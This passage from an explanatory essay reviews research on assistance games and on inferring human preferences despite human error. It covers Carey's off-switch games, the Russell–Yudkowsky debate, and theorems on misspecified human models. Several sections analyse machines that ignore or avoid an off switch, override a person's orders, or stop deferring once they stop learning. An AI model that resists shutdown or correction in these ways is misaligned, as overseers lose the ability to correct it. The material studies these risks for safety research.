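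$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_{t+m}\,\|\,b_t)\,\big]$$

Here $b_t$ is the machine's belief now, $b_{t+m}$ is its belief $m$ steps later, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. The formula gives how much the machine expects its beliefs to change. Cohen cited a theorem that this quantity falls to zero fairly quickly as an agent follows its policy. Shah agreed that uncertainty matters only while there is still something to learn. A machine can therefore be very uncertain and still have no reason to ask questions.

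Yudkowsky found that designers can't keep the machine deferring by making it believe that watching people will never teach it anything. The machine accepts shutdown only because it thinks people know what they want and will act on it. But if they act on it, the machine can learn by watching them, so a machine that thinks their behavior reveals nothing has no reason to let them take over.

### A wrong sign and a missing feature

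Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out how an ordinary programming error affects a machine's deference to a person. In his games, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the gamble is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows $\theta$, and she tells the machine what to do.

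In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The machine then values the gamble at 2 or 54, so it gambles no matter what the person tells it to do. In 5 percent of all cases, the error coincides with $\theta = 1$ and the person loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

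Carey then added an off switch in several versions:

| Arrangement | What the faulty machine does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| It decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| Its program forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Its program forces it to obey, but it can avoid the situation in which the switch works | Avoids that situation | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the machine without the error | 0 |
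| As above, but shutdown pays what it would have earned by continuing, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same payment, but avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Avoids the switch | Negative |

A small detail, such as whether the machine has some use for the switch's parts, can account for the difference between the last two rows. The off-switch theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the machine has the correct beliefs about $\theta$ given its evidence, and a machine with the wrong reward function misinterprets that evidence. Carey's machine also assumes that the person errs less than 1 percent of the time, so it dismisses her order to shut down much as the assistant dismissed Nora's refusal.

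This example is a little unfair, because the error occurs in a tenth of all cases, yet the machine gives it no probability. If "my reward function has the wrong sign" were among its hypotheses, an order to take the safe action would be strong evidence for it, and the machine would obey. Carey answers that designers would have to add a hypothesis for every error that could matter, including errors in the prior, in the discount rate and in how the machine classifies actions. Reasoning over all of these is intractable, so designers would have to take shortcuts, which would also have to be free of bugs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, accepts his conclusion that badly specified uncertainty can still produce a machine that resists correction.

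Carey thought an off switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right, because people want it for when everything else has failed. He proposed a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the machine's actions. The machine would need to have a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

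Russell's own group had found the same weakness a few months earlier. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when a robot that can overrule a person's orders has the wrong model of her. They described each action by ten features and defined the person's reward as a weighted sum of those features. The robot had to learn the weights from her orders. To make its model wrong, they gave it a list with extra or missing features.

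With extra features, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to, but it still outperformed a robot that always obeyed and eventually reached the maximum advantage. Missing features made it disobey too often, sometimes so much that the person would have been better off with the always-obedient robot.

Suppose a kitchen robot describes coffee only by strength, and Nora orders medium. A positive weight on strength would make the strongest cup best, and a negative weight would make the weakest best. Since no value of the weight makes medium the single best choice, the robot treats her order as a mistake. If it also tracked bitterness, it might find weights that explain the order.

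Milli and colleagues recommended giving robots more features rather than fewer, along with a test for missing ones. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each, it estimates the feature weights from that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is best under those weights. A robot with complete features nearly always passes this check. If the robot fails too often, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

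Carey found an error that the test would miss. Suppose the machine classifies shutting down and some other action as the same action. The person keeps ordering a shutdown, and the machine records that it predicted her perfectly. After the trial period, it performs the other action forever.

### Giving every hypothesis a chance

To avoid leaving out the truth, *Human Compatible* proposes that a machine should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis. The book's suggestion for doing this, as Rohin Shah described it, is an *expandable prior*. The machine starts with fairly simple hypotheses and adds more complicated ones if the simple ones explain the data badly. At the limit, it might reach the *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favors shorter programs.

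The rule works well in the hotel example. Suppose the assistant gives a 1 percent probability to the hypothesis that the hotel is worth −30, and Nora again errs 1 percent of the time. Booking at once is now worth 9.6 and asking is worth 9.8, so the assistant asks. If she refuses, the probability of the bad hypothesis rises from 1 to 50 percent. The expected value of booking falls to −10, so the assistant does not book the hotel.

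But a probability can be above zero and still be too small. If the bad hypothesis starts at 0.1 percent, the assistant books without asking. Even if it asked and she refused, the probability would rise only to about 9 percent, and the assistant would still estimate the value of booking at 6.4. If her errors were independent, a second refusal would persuade it not to book. Under the never-zero rule, enough evidence of the right kind could correct the machine, but the rule doesn't make the machine wait for that evidence before doing something irreversible.

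An assistant that can expand its prior also needs a way to tell when to do so. If Nora errs 1 percent of the time, three refusals in a row would be a one-in-a-million event, which gives the assistant good reason to look for hypotheses beyond price, comfort and distance. Other omissions don't produce such improbable behavior. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, the model in which a person enjoys boring work is right on 99 days out of 100, so nothing in the data would look badly wrong until she passed up the work for her real goal.

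Shah thought the approach could work in principle and saw two practical difficulties. It might take too much computation, and it wasn't clear how it would handle preferences that change over time. Russell wanted more research on both.

Maintaining a wide range of hypotheses may be hard too. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers systems that modify themselves to score well on a narrow measure. Such a system could discard distinctions that don't affect its score but that people need to correct it, such as the difference between consent and its absence. It would then treat corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. This is the missing-feature problem again, except that the machine dropped a feature its designers had included. The argument is theoretical, with some empirical illustrations but no evidence from deployed systems.

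Shah didn't find the objections of Carey and Yudkowsky decisive. He argued that once a machine with sound beliefs has learned all it can, those beliefs should include that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed, so maximizing the average over its remaining hypotheses should turn out well. He wrote that the objections are worrying only if nobody can write down even a reasonable prior, which he called "quite a strong claim."

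This is persuasive for the worst errors. People leave overwhelming evidence that they want to stay alive, and a machine would need a very strange prior to miss it. But Shah also remarked that the objection might apply if the machine had a good prior and a wrong model of how behavior relates to preferences, which is a more troubling possibility than he made it sound.

### Why a broad prior cannot settle everything

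Bayes' rule, the updating rule that the kitchen robot used, compares two hypotheses like this:

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The left side is the odds after seeing data $D$, and the last factor is the odds before. The middle factor compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. If each hypothesis is a planner paired with a reward function, and both pairs predict the same behavior, the middle factor is always 1, so the odds stay the same whatever the person does.

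Nora might drink coffee at ten at night because she values it more than the sleep, or because she has a stubborn habit. Suppose both hypotheses predict the same behavior, and the same replies when the robot asks her about it. If the designers start the robot at 80 percent for the first hypothesis and 20 percent for the second, its probabilities will be unchanged after a thousand nights.

Suppose coffee is better than decaf by 1 if Nora values the cup, and worse by 3 if she values her sleep. If the designers give these possibilities probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, coffee comes out ahead by 0.2 on average, so the robot brews coffee every night. At 70 and 30 percent, coffee comes out behind by 0.2, so it brews decaf every night. The designers' guess determines which drink the robot makes, and nothing Nora does can change that. Asking her wouldn't help, since she would give the same answer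 whichever she values.

This robot obeys the never-zero rule. Its hypotheses included the truth from the start, and the truth never lost any probability. A broad prior therefore keeps the truth from being left out, but it doesn't help the robot distinguish the truth from other hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves a milder version for a single observation. Suppose an action is one of $k$ equally good choices under the true goal and one of $m$ under a rival goal, with $k$ no larger than $m$. If the robot starts with probability $b$ for the true goal and the person chooses perfectly, one observation of that action raises it to

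$$\frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)\,k}$$

which always stays below 1. If the robot is deciding whether Nora likes only coffee or likes coffee and tea equally, starting at even odds, one morning of coffee raises "only coffee" to 67 percent. More mornings would raise it further, since someone who likes both would sometimes make tea. But if the same actions are best under both goals, then $k = m$ and the observation changes nothing. A person who knew that the robot was watching might choose a more telling action, but that wouldn't separate two planner–reward pairs that predict the same teaching.

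The universal prior is no help with this. It includes both the reasonable explanation of Nora's behavior and the reversed one, and their programs are about equally long. If they have probabilities $p$ and $q$, the average of their reward functions is

$$p\,R + q\,(-R) = (p - q)\,R$$

If these were the only two explanations, the machine would serve Nora's values or their opposite depending on which program was a few symbols shorter. Russell's minimal rationality excludes the reversed explanation by restricting planners, which widening the range of reward functions cannot do.

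People often answered Armstrong's theorem by proposing that a machine start with a prior over preferences and update it. Armstrong wrote in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that he had come to think the prior was of little use and almost the whole problem lay in the updating. The machine can't calculate $P(D \mid h)$, the probability of the data given a hypothesis, until someone has told it how preferences lead to behavior.

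The harm from the remaining ambiguity would depend on what the machine can do. Explanations that pass Russell's test agree about most easy choices, including the choice to go on living, so Shah's point is still partly right. They disagree about habits, addictions and situations nobody has faced. A household robot could get these wrong without much harm, but a machine that could remake a city would constantly create unfamiliar situations, where the designers' initial odds would matter much more.

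Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at Russell's center, wrote *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* soon after the book appeared. He noted that Russell had partly answered Yudkowsky by wanting the machine's hypotheses to include the truth and letting it add new features. But Turner didn't see what would stop a machine whose hypotheses left nothing out from working out a person's entire policy, updating on it and refusing further correction. He allowed that this might be fine if one were really confident that the person's true preferences could be extracted from the policy.

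His larger worry was that the approach needs many components to be "right enough." The machine needs good models of human mistakes and of what people believe, and it has to locate the person whose preferences it is learning. Locating her is harder than it sounds, because designers would have to point to her inside a model of the world that the machine hasn't built yet and may divide up differently from theirs. If the machine picked out something slightly different from her, it would extrapolate that thing's "preferences" instead.

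Turner preferred a design in which the machine estimates how highly a person would rate each action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. He expected errors in these estimates to make the machine less useful but not to make it act against her. Readers replied that someone would still have to specify what thinking at length means, and that such a machine might avoid learning facts that she would rather it didn't know. Turner answered that his design would at least fail less badly. That is a reasonable argument for preferring the design, but it isn't evidence that the design would work.

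### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

The two sides argued directly in October 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* with comments from Russell and Yudkowsky. Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's objection with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The machine may seem willing to defer while it is uncertain about the color, but once it learns that the color is red, it has no further use for people.

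Russell first disputed the claim that nobody knows how to build a machine that plays assistance games. He thought this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that people can program directly. He pointed out that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, is partly an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train powerful systems to pursue clear goals in artificial environments such as board games. But he said that nobody knows how to give such a system goals about objects in the outside world. For example, people could reward it for what a webcam shows, but not for the actual paperclips in front of the webcam.

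They next argued about whether learning values only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Alexander had written that designers no longer have to write down a person's preferences but must instead write down the rules for inferring them, and get those rules right the first time. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that anyone had such a rule or that having one would make a machine accept correction.

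To explain why, Yudkowsky distinguished a *sovereign*, whose goals are so good that nobody would ever need to stop it, from a corrigible machine, which lets people stop it even if its goals are bad. He argued that a perfect learning rule would produce a sovereign, which would be wonderful, but the machine still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule. If the programmers had left something out of the code, such as the minus sign in Carey's games, the machine wouldn't let them put it back.

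Russell thought this objection rested on a misunderstanding of his proposal. His machine starts with a weak prior and gradually converges. While it might still learn more, it acts cautiously, asks permission and observes. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal zero probability, as in a prior that says people want paperclips in one of three colors. Yudkowsky replied that the machine doesn't have to be certain to stop investigating. It stops when it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of gathering it, and it will protect itself earlier if it foresees this.

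Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing here, though the equal-odds result shows why more clearly than his paperclip example does. Russell is right that a machine with a broad prior needn't become certain of anything false, but it converges only to the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and then acts on their average. How good that average is depends on what the designers assumed about human error.

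Like Shah, Russell had no objection to a machine staying on and only observing, as long as this is guaranteed to be harmless. Without that guarantee, he said, the machine would ask first. But the assistant that booked the hotel was just as certain that the booking couldn't leave Nora worse off.

Finally, Russell argued that the prior could be slightly wrong. Suppose it rules out the true utility function $U^*$ but includes a function $U'$ that is 0.1 percent different, in the sense that maximizing it gives people at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had. They would probably still be much better off than if they had pursued $U^*$ without help. This is correct as he put it, and one can prove something similar for functions that are close everywhere. Let $x^*$ be the best outcome under $U^*$ and $x'$ the best under $U'$. If the two functions never differ by more than $\delta$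 on any outcome, then

$$U^*(x') \;\ge\; U'(x') - \delta \;\ge\; U'(x^*) - \delta \;\ge\; U^*(x^*) - 2\delta$$

so the machine's choice costs people at most $2\delta$.

"0.1 percent different" is much less reassuring if it means wrong about 0.1 percent of outcomes. Suppose a robot can serve Nora a thousand different desserts. It correctly rates 999 of them between 0 and 10, but its ratings don't account for her severe almond allergy, so it rates the almond cake 11 and serves it. A machine that picks the highest-rated option tends to pick one it has overrated, so a rare error can determine everything it does.

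Arbital lists several cases in which a small error does not lead to a fight. The best outcome may be the same under both functions, or the machine may have only a limited task that leaves most of the world alone. It may also expect to lose more by resisting people than it would gain. But in the 2022 exchange, Yudkowsky claimed that any rule anyone could currently state would end up with an average so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy all of those values. He gave no proof. His article says that, as of 2017, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal, which is discouraging but doesn't prove that future proposals will fail.

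Alexander thought the dispute depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that couldn't be corrected. If it can't, Russell's arguments hold, and if it can, Yudkowsky's do. Russell needs the off switch to work while the machine is learning, and he expects the learning to go well enough that people will need the switch less and less, but Yudkowsky and Carey want it to work if the learning itself is broken.

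A machine whose hypotheses leave out the truth would need an unusual belief to shut down on its own judgment. When it saw people running for the switch, it would have to conclude that its reasoning about their values would still be wrong after it had taken their alarm into account. Ordinarily a machine updates on new evidence and then trusts the result. Yudkowsky compared the belief he wanted to an old puzzle in decision theory, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, he will have chosen the city where he dies. Some unusual decision theories can represent that predicament, but Yudkowsky did not know whether any of them would produce a machine that shuts down. Carey's module wouldn't require this belief, since it would override the machine whatever the machine believed, but the machine would still need a reason to leave the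 module alone.

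## Can human error be learned along with human preferences?

Even a robot that considers every possible reward function can't interpret Nora's late coffee without a model of her mistakes. Designers could write that model by hand, as Steinhardt and Evans did for Alice's procrastination, but they would have to guess the right bias in advance. Researchers at Berkeley tried having the machine learn a person's mistakes and preferences together from data. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that this fails without added assumptions, so each attempt should be judged by which assumptions it added and how much they achieved.

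### Learning the planner

Shah led one of these attempts and published it a few months after he closed his essay series. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that treats errors as random can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. If its designers had programmed it to assume hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

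Their alternative was a neural network that learns the planner. The network imitates a standard planning procedure, which repeatedly works out how good each square of a map is from how good its neighbors are, several times over. Training can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until it reproduces a person's behavior, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a reversed planner could also be the same in every task, so they tried two further assumptions. The first was that the person's rewards are already known in some tasks. They trained a network to model the planner on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second was that the person is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner,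 then adjusted the planner and rewards together, moving away from optimal planning only as far as needed to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

No real people took part. The researchers simulated a perfect planner and five biased ones, and a version of each that also made random errors. A "naive" hyperbolic discounter drifted toward a small reward nearby and stayed there. A "sophisticated" one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it. Another saw only nearby rewards, and the last two overestimated or underestimated their control over where they went. The table gives the share of the highest possible reward that a robot would earn by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred:

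| What the robot did | Demonstrators without random errors | Demonstrators with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learning the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learning both, starting from rationality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learning both, with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
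| Exact planning program, assuming near-perfect choice | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, though only by six to ten points over noisy rationality. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact program recovered 98 percent of the reward and the learned planners about 87 percent, so Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision lost more reward than learning the bias gained. That is true for the demonstrators who made no random errors. But the exact program did much worse on the others, and the learned planners clearly beat it over all twelve. The full results therefore support learning the planner more strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests.

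The 3 percent row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without a push toward rationality, the network inferred rewards that were almost useless, yet it was the best predictor of the group. When the researchers moved the walls of the maze, it predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves 72 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the exact program. The exact program scored low partly because several moves are often equally good. Still, anyone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the network, which had learned next to nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, much as Christiano had warned.

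Both successful assumptions are normative. Somebody has to decide what a person wants in the tasks with known rewards, or decide that she is close enough to optimal that it is sensible to start by assuming she is rational. Shah and colleagues admit that the assumption about similar tasks is also strong. People may have separate habits and rules of thumb for each kind of task, so what a robot learns about Nora's mistakes in traffic may not apply to her coffee.

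### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the preferences of someone who makes mistakes are often easier to infer than those of someone who makes none, provided the model of those mistakes is correct.

They started from the Bellman equation, the standard description of perfect planning:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

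The value $V$ of a situation $s$ is the expected sum of the immediate reward $r$ and the discounted value of the next situation, $s'$, when a person takes the best action $a$. Changing part of this calculation produces a bias. A smaller discount factor $\gamma$ makes a person short-sighted. Exaggerating the most likely outcomes in the transition probabilities $P$ gives her an illusion of control, and replacing the maximum with a noisy choice makes her careless. The researchers built eight biases in this way and varied the strength of each.

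In 20 small random environments, the robot knew the human's bias exactly and had to find the right reward function among 64. For seven of the eight biases, a long demonstration revealed more about the reward function at some strength of the bias than perfect choices did. The exception was a model of how people feel about gains and losses. A simulated driver shows how a bias can help. If she plans well, she merges between two cars however much she cares about speed, so merging reveals nothing about how much she cares. If she is short-sighted, she swerves off the road to overtake only when she cares enough about speed, so swerving reveals that she does. A driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed less than 1 percent of what the robot could have learned about her preferences, and one who planned three steps ahead revealed half.

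Even random mistakes can help a robot learn preferences. If Nora never made one, the robot would see her make coffee every morning and learn only that she prefers it. If she is noisily rational with $\beta = 2$, she makes tea on 27 percent of mornings when the gap between the drinks is one half, 12 percent when it is 1, and 2 percent when it is 2. As long as the robot knows $\beta$, it can use how often she makes tea to infer how strongly she prefers coffee.

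All of this depends on the robot having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume that people with systematic biases were noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because she can't see the large one further away, and the robot concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Similarly, programs that learn teamwork by playing with copies of themselves do badly with human partners, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

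A roughly correct model of human bias was often good enough. A robot given the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Knowing that Nora tends to neglect the future would help, for example, even without knowing exactly how much. A robot that assumed a different form of short-sightedness from the person's own also usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

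These people were simulated too, and the reason Chan and colleagues give applies to the whole field. To check whether an algorithm has inferred a real person's preferences, researchers would need to know those preferences. They could ask her or watch her, but they would then rely on their own assumptions about her mistakes. If those assumptions were wrong, the test would confirm the wrong answer. The theorem about machines therefore also limits how well researchers can evaluate them.

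### Why risky choices reveal more

Russell's own contribution used a simpler setting, in which a person makes many separate yes-or-no decisions and may be wrong about the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The loss is $c$ for treating a healthy patient and $1-c$ for failing to treat a sick one. Both losses are above zero, so a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. The unknown preference is how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

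Let $q$ be the probability that a particular patient is having a heart attack, given what the doctor sees. Treating has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,c$ and not treating one of $q\,(1-c)$, so she should treat when

$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q \ge c$$

A doctor who starts treating at a 20 percent risk has $c = 0.2$, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment. To find $c$, an observer looks for the risk at which her decisions change.

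Uncertainty helps because a cautious doctor and one who worries about overtreatment decide differently only in borderline cases. If every patient were obviously sick or obviously well, any sensible doctor would treat the sick and send the well home, whatever her values. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in such a world no algorithm can learn $c$ precisely, however many decisions it observes.

Their main theorem gives the number of decisions an observer needs. Suppose the probability that a patient's risk falls within $\varepsilon$ above $c$ is at least $p_c\,\varepsilon$, and likewise below. Then the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

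$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions. The proof is short. The estimate can be too far off only if none of the $m$ patients fell into one of the two borderline ranges. For each range, the probability of this is at most $(1-p_c\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-m p_c \varepsilon}$. With patients spread evenly over all levels of risk, 74 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. No method can do much better, since the researchers also prove a lower limit that matches this number up to a constant factor.

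Laidlaw and Russell then let the doctor, who has been perfect so far, make systematic mistakes, such as looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows that she does this, the same number of decisions is still enough. The observer only has to calculate each patient's risk from those two readings, as she does, and find her threshold on that scale. The theorem requires that a change in $c$ move her decisions in only one direction, so that a doctor who becomes more worried about missed heart attacks treats some additional patients and doesn't send home anyone she would have treated before.

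The harder case is a doctor who ignores some of the evidence when the observer doesn't know which evidence she ignores. Say she sends home a patient with an alarming heart trace and normal blood pressure. She may be ignoring the trace, or she may be very reluctant to treat anyone needlessly. Her decisions about other patients can help distinguish the two. If she treats patients who have the same overall risk but high blood pressure, she is probably ignoring the trace. Here the observer learns a mistake and a preference together. The number of decisions the observer needs now grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, and an extra condition has to hold. Roughly, no rival account of what she ignores may match her decisions by coincidence at one value of $c$ and then diverge at nearby values.

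This is the best positive result in the program, and it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it rules out most planners from the start. The doctor is assumed to always choose the best rule among those she considers, and never to prefer wrong decisions to right ones. The second condition resembles Russell's minimal rationality. Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming only that her decisions are close to optimal isn't enough, because even unlimited data would then leave $c$ undetermined.

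Suppose the method is applied to Nora's coffee, and a cup at four in the afternoon has a 10 percent chance of keeping her awake, one at seven 40 percent, and one at ten 90 percent. If she skips the cup only at ten, the risk she will accept lies between 40 and 90 percent, which is evidence of how she weighs coffee against sleep. But she drinks it at ten as well. Either the cup is worth a nearly certain bad night to her, or she doesn't take the hour into account. Both explanations fit every evening, since a person who ignores a risk never makes a borderline decision about it. The method therefore fails in the case the critics cared about, where someone makes the same mistake every time.

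Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating $c$ separately for insured and uninsured patients to check whether a doctor treats them differently. If she does, the method counts the difference as part of her preferences, even though she might consider it a prejudice she would like to be rid of.

The paper is purely theoretical and has no data from real doctors. It also assumes that the observer knows the true risks and that people weigh risks as expected-utility theory prescribes. Psychologists have long disputed the second assumption.

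### How wrong can the model be?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error. If small flaws in the model cause only small errors about preferences, researchers can expect steady progress as they improve it. But if small flaws can cause enormous errors, even an improved model could get preferences badly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a theorem for each possibility.

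The negative result applies whenever actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model of the person and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the robot's estimate of her $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible. The proof gives this person a quirk. If she has one particular value of $\theta$, she is vastly more likely to take the actions that the robot saw, but only within a range so narrow that her overall behavior hardly changes. The robot's model omits this quirk, so the robot attributes the actions to a different $\theta$.

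No real person has quirks arranged around a robot's data set, and Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. Their good news needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her toward vanilla. The expected error then stays within a fixed multiple of the model's error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

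Here $\theta^*$ describes the person's true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the robot's estimate. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far her real policy $\pi^*$ is from the robot's model $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant $c$, which is unrelated to the doctor's, measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the right-hand side halves the largest possible error. But the researchers show with an example that the condition can fail even in simple navigation problems.

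They tested this with simulated biases in small mazes and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. They also collected demonstrations from ten real people, which the other studies had not done. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. A robot that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the pad. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers shifted its model toward how the ten people played, and the researchers saw no sign of a small flaw in the model causing a large error.

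This evidence is welcome but very narrow. The researchers could check the robot's answer because they had chosen the goal themselves, which avoids the grading problem that Chan and colleagues described. The unknown preference was a single number, the position of the pad. The theorem assumes that the data identify a unique $\theta$, so it does not cover the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about.

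Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford asked for a stronger guarantee. They wanted to know which mistakes in the model a robot can make and still learn the right reward function, whatever that function is. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the answer for the standard models, assuming unlimited data:

| What the robot gets wrong | What it still learns correctly |
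|---|---|
| How careless the person is ($\beta$), if she is equally careless everywhere | How she ranks all policies |
| Anything else about a noisily rational person, as long as the best actions remain her most frequent ones | Which policies are best for her, but not how she ranks the others |
| Anything at all, if the robot assumes perfect choice | No guarantee |
| How much she discounts the future | No guarantee |
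| What she believes her actions will lead to | No guarantee |

The second row covers many patterns of human error, and the robot will still learn what is best for the person. But it doesn't cover Nora's late coffee if that is a mistake, because then her most frequent action is the worse one. The last two rows were surprising because researchers often choose a discount factor rather arbitrarily.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. They prove that for any error in the discount factor, however small, the reward function the robot infers can be about 0.5 or more away from the true one. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct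 reward function.

A loan shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot assumes that tomorrow's rewards count for 0.9 of today's, and imagine a loan that gives Nora 90 today and costs her 100 tomorrow. At a factor of 0.9, the loan is worth exactly nothing. A reward function with the loan built in therefore predicts the same behavior as one without it, however large the loan is. But if her real factor is 0.91, the loan is worth $90 - 91 = -1$ to her, and one a million times larger is worth minus a million. The robot can't rule out a reward function that contains the larger loan, and that function would judge almost everything by how much borrowing it involved. The general form of such an addition is

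$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation. In the example, $\Phi$ is 100 when Nora is in debt and 0 otherwise. Fair bets cause the same trouble when the robot is wrong about what she expects to happen. A bet that is exactly fair at the odds the robot assumes is slightly unfair at the real odds, and raising the stakes magnifies the difference without limit.

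A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed behavior. In any model where behavior changes smoothly with rewards, including noisy rationality, two people can act almost identically and have nearly opposite preferences. Nora might make coffee on 50.5 percent of mornings if she slightly prefers it and on 49.5 percent if she slightly prefers tea, so a tiny misreading of the data reverses the conclusion. Someone who chooses almost at random may still care a lot, because behavior reveals only the product of how much they care and how carefully they choose. For example, people choose almost at random between pension plans they don't understand, even though the choice matters a great deal to them.

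Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people. They also criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the numerical distance between two reward functions. This distance can be large even when one function is a positive multiple of the other, and so ranks all options the same way, and tiny when the two functions rank all options in opposite order.

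Hong and colleagues derived a limit on the damage that a slightly wrong discount factor can do, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. Part of the explanation is that the limit is loose. If the real and assumed factors are both about 0.99 and rewards never exceed 1, it multiplies the difference between the factors by about 20,000 for each available action. The larger part is that Hong and colleagues' robots had to find only one unknown number, which left no room for a hidden loan. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and acknowledge that excluding some might avoid their results, as long as the true one remains.

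The optimists therefore have the better case when a robot has a narrow task. Its designers can describe the few things it doesn't know, and a rough model of human error will usually be enough. They can't restrict the possibilities this way for a robot meant to learn complete preferences, and if they follow Russell's advice never to give any hypothesis zero probability, the robot has to consider even the strange ones. A prior that makes those very unlikely would help, since few people secretly value debt for its own sake. But the designers would have to get that prior right too, without help from Nora's behavior.

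### People do it all the time

Readers repeatedly told Armstrong that his theorem had to be missing something, since people constantly infer what others want, and those others often agree with the inference. Everyone can tell that a red-faced man who is shouting and throwing punches is angry.

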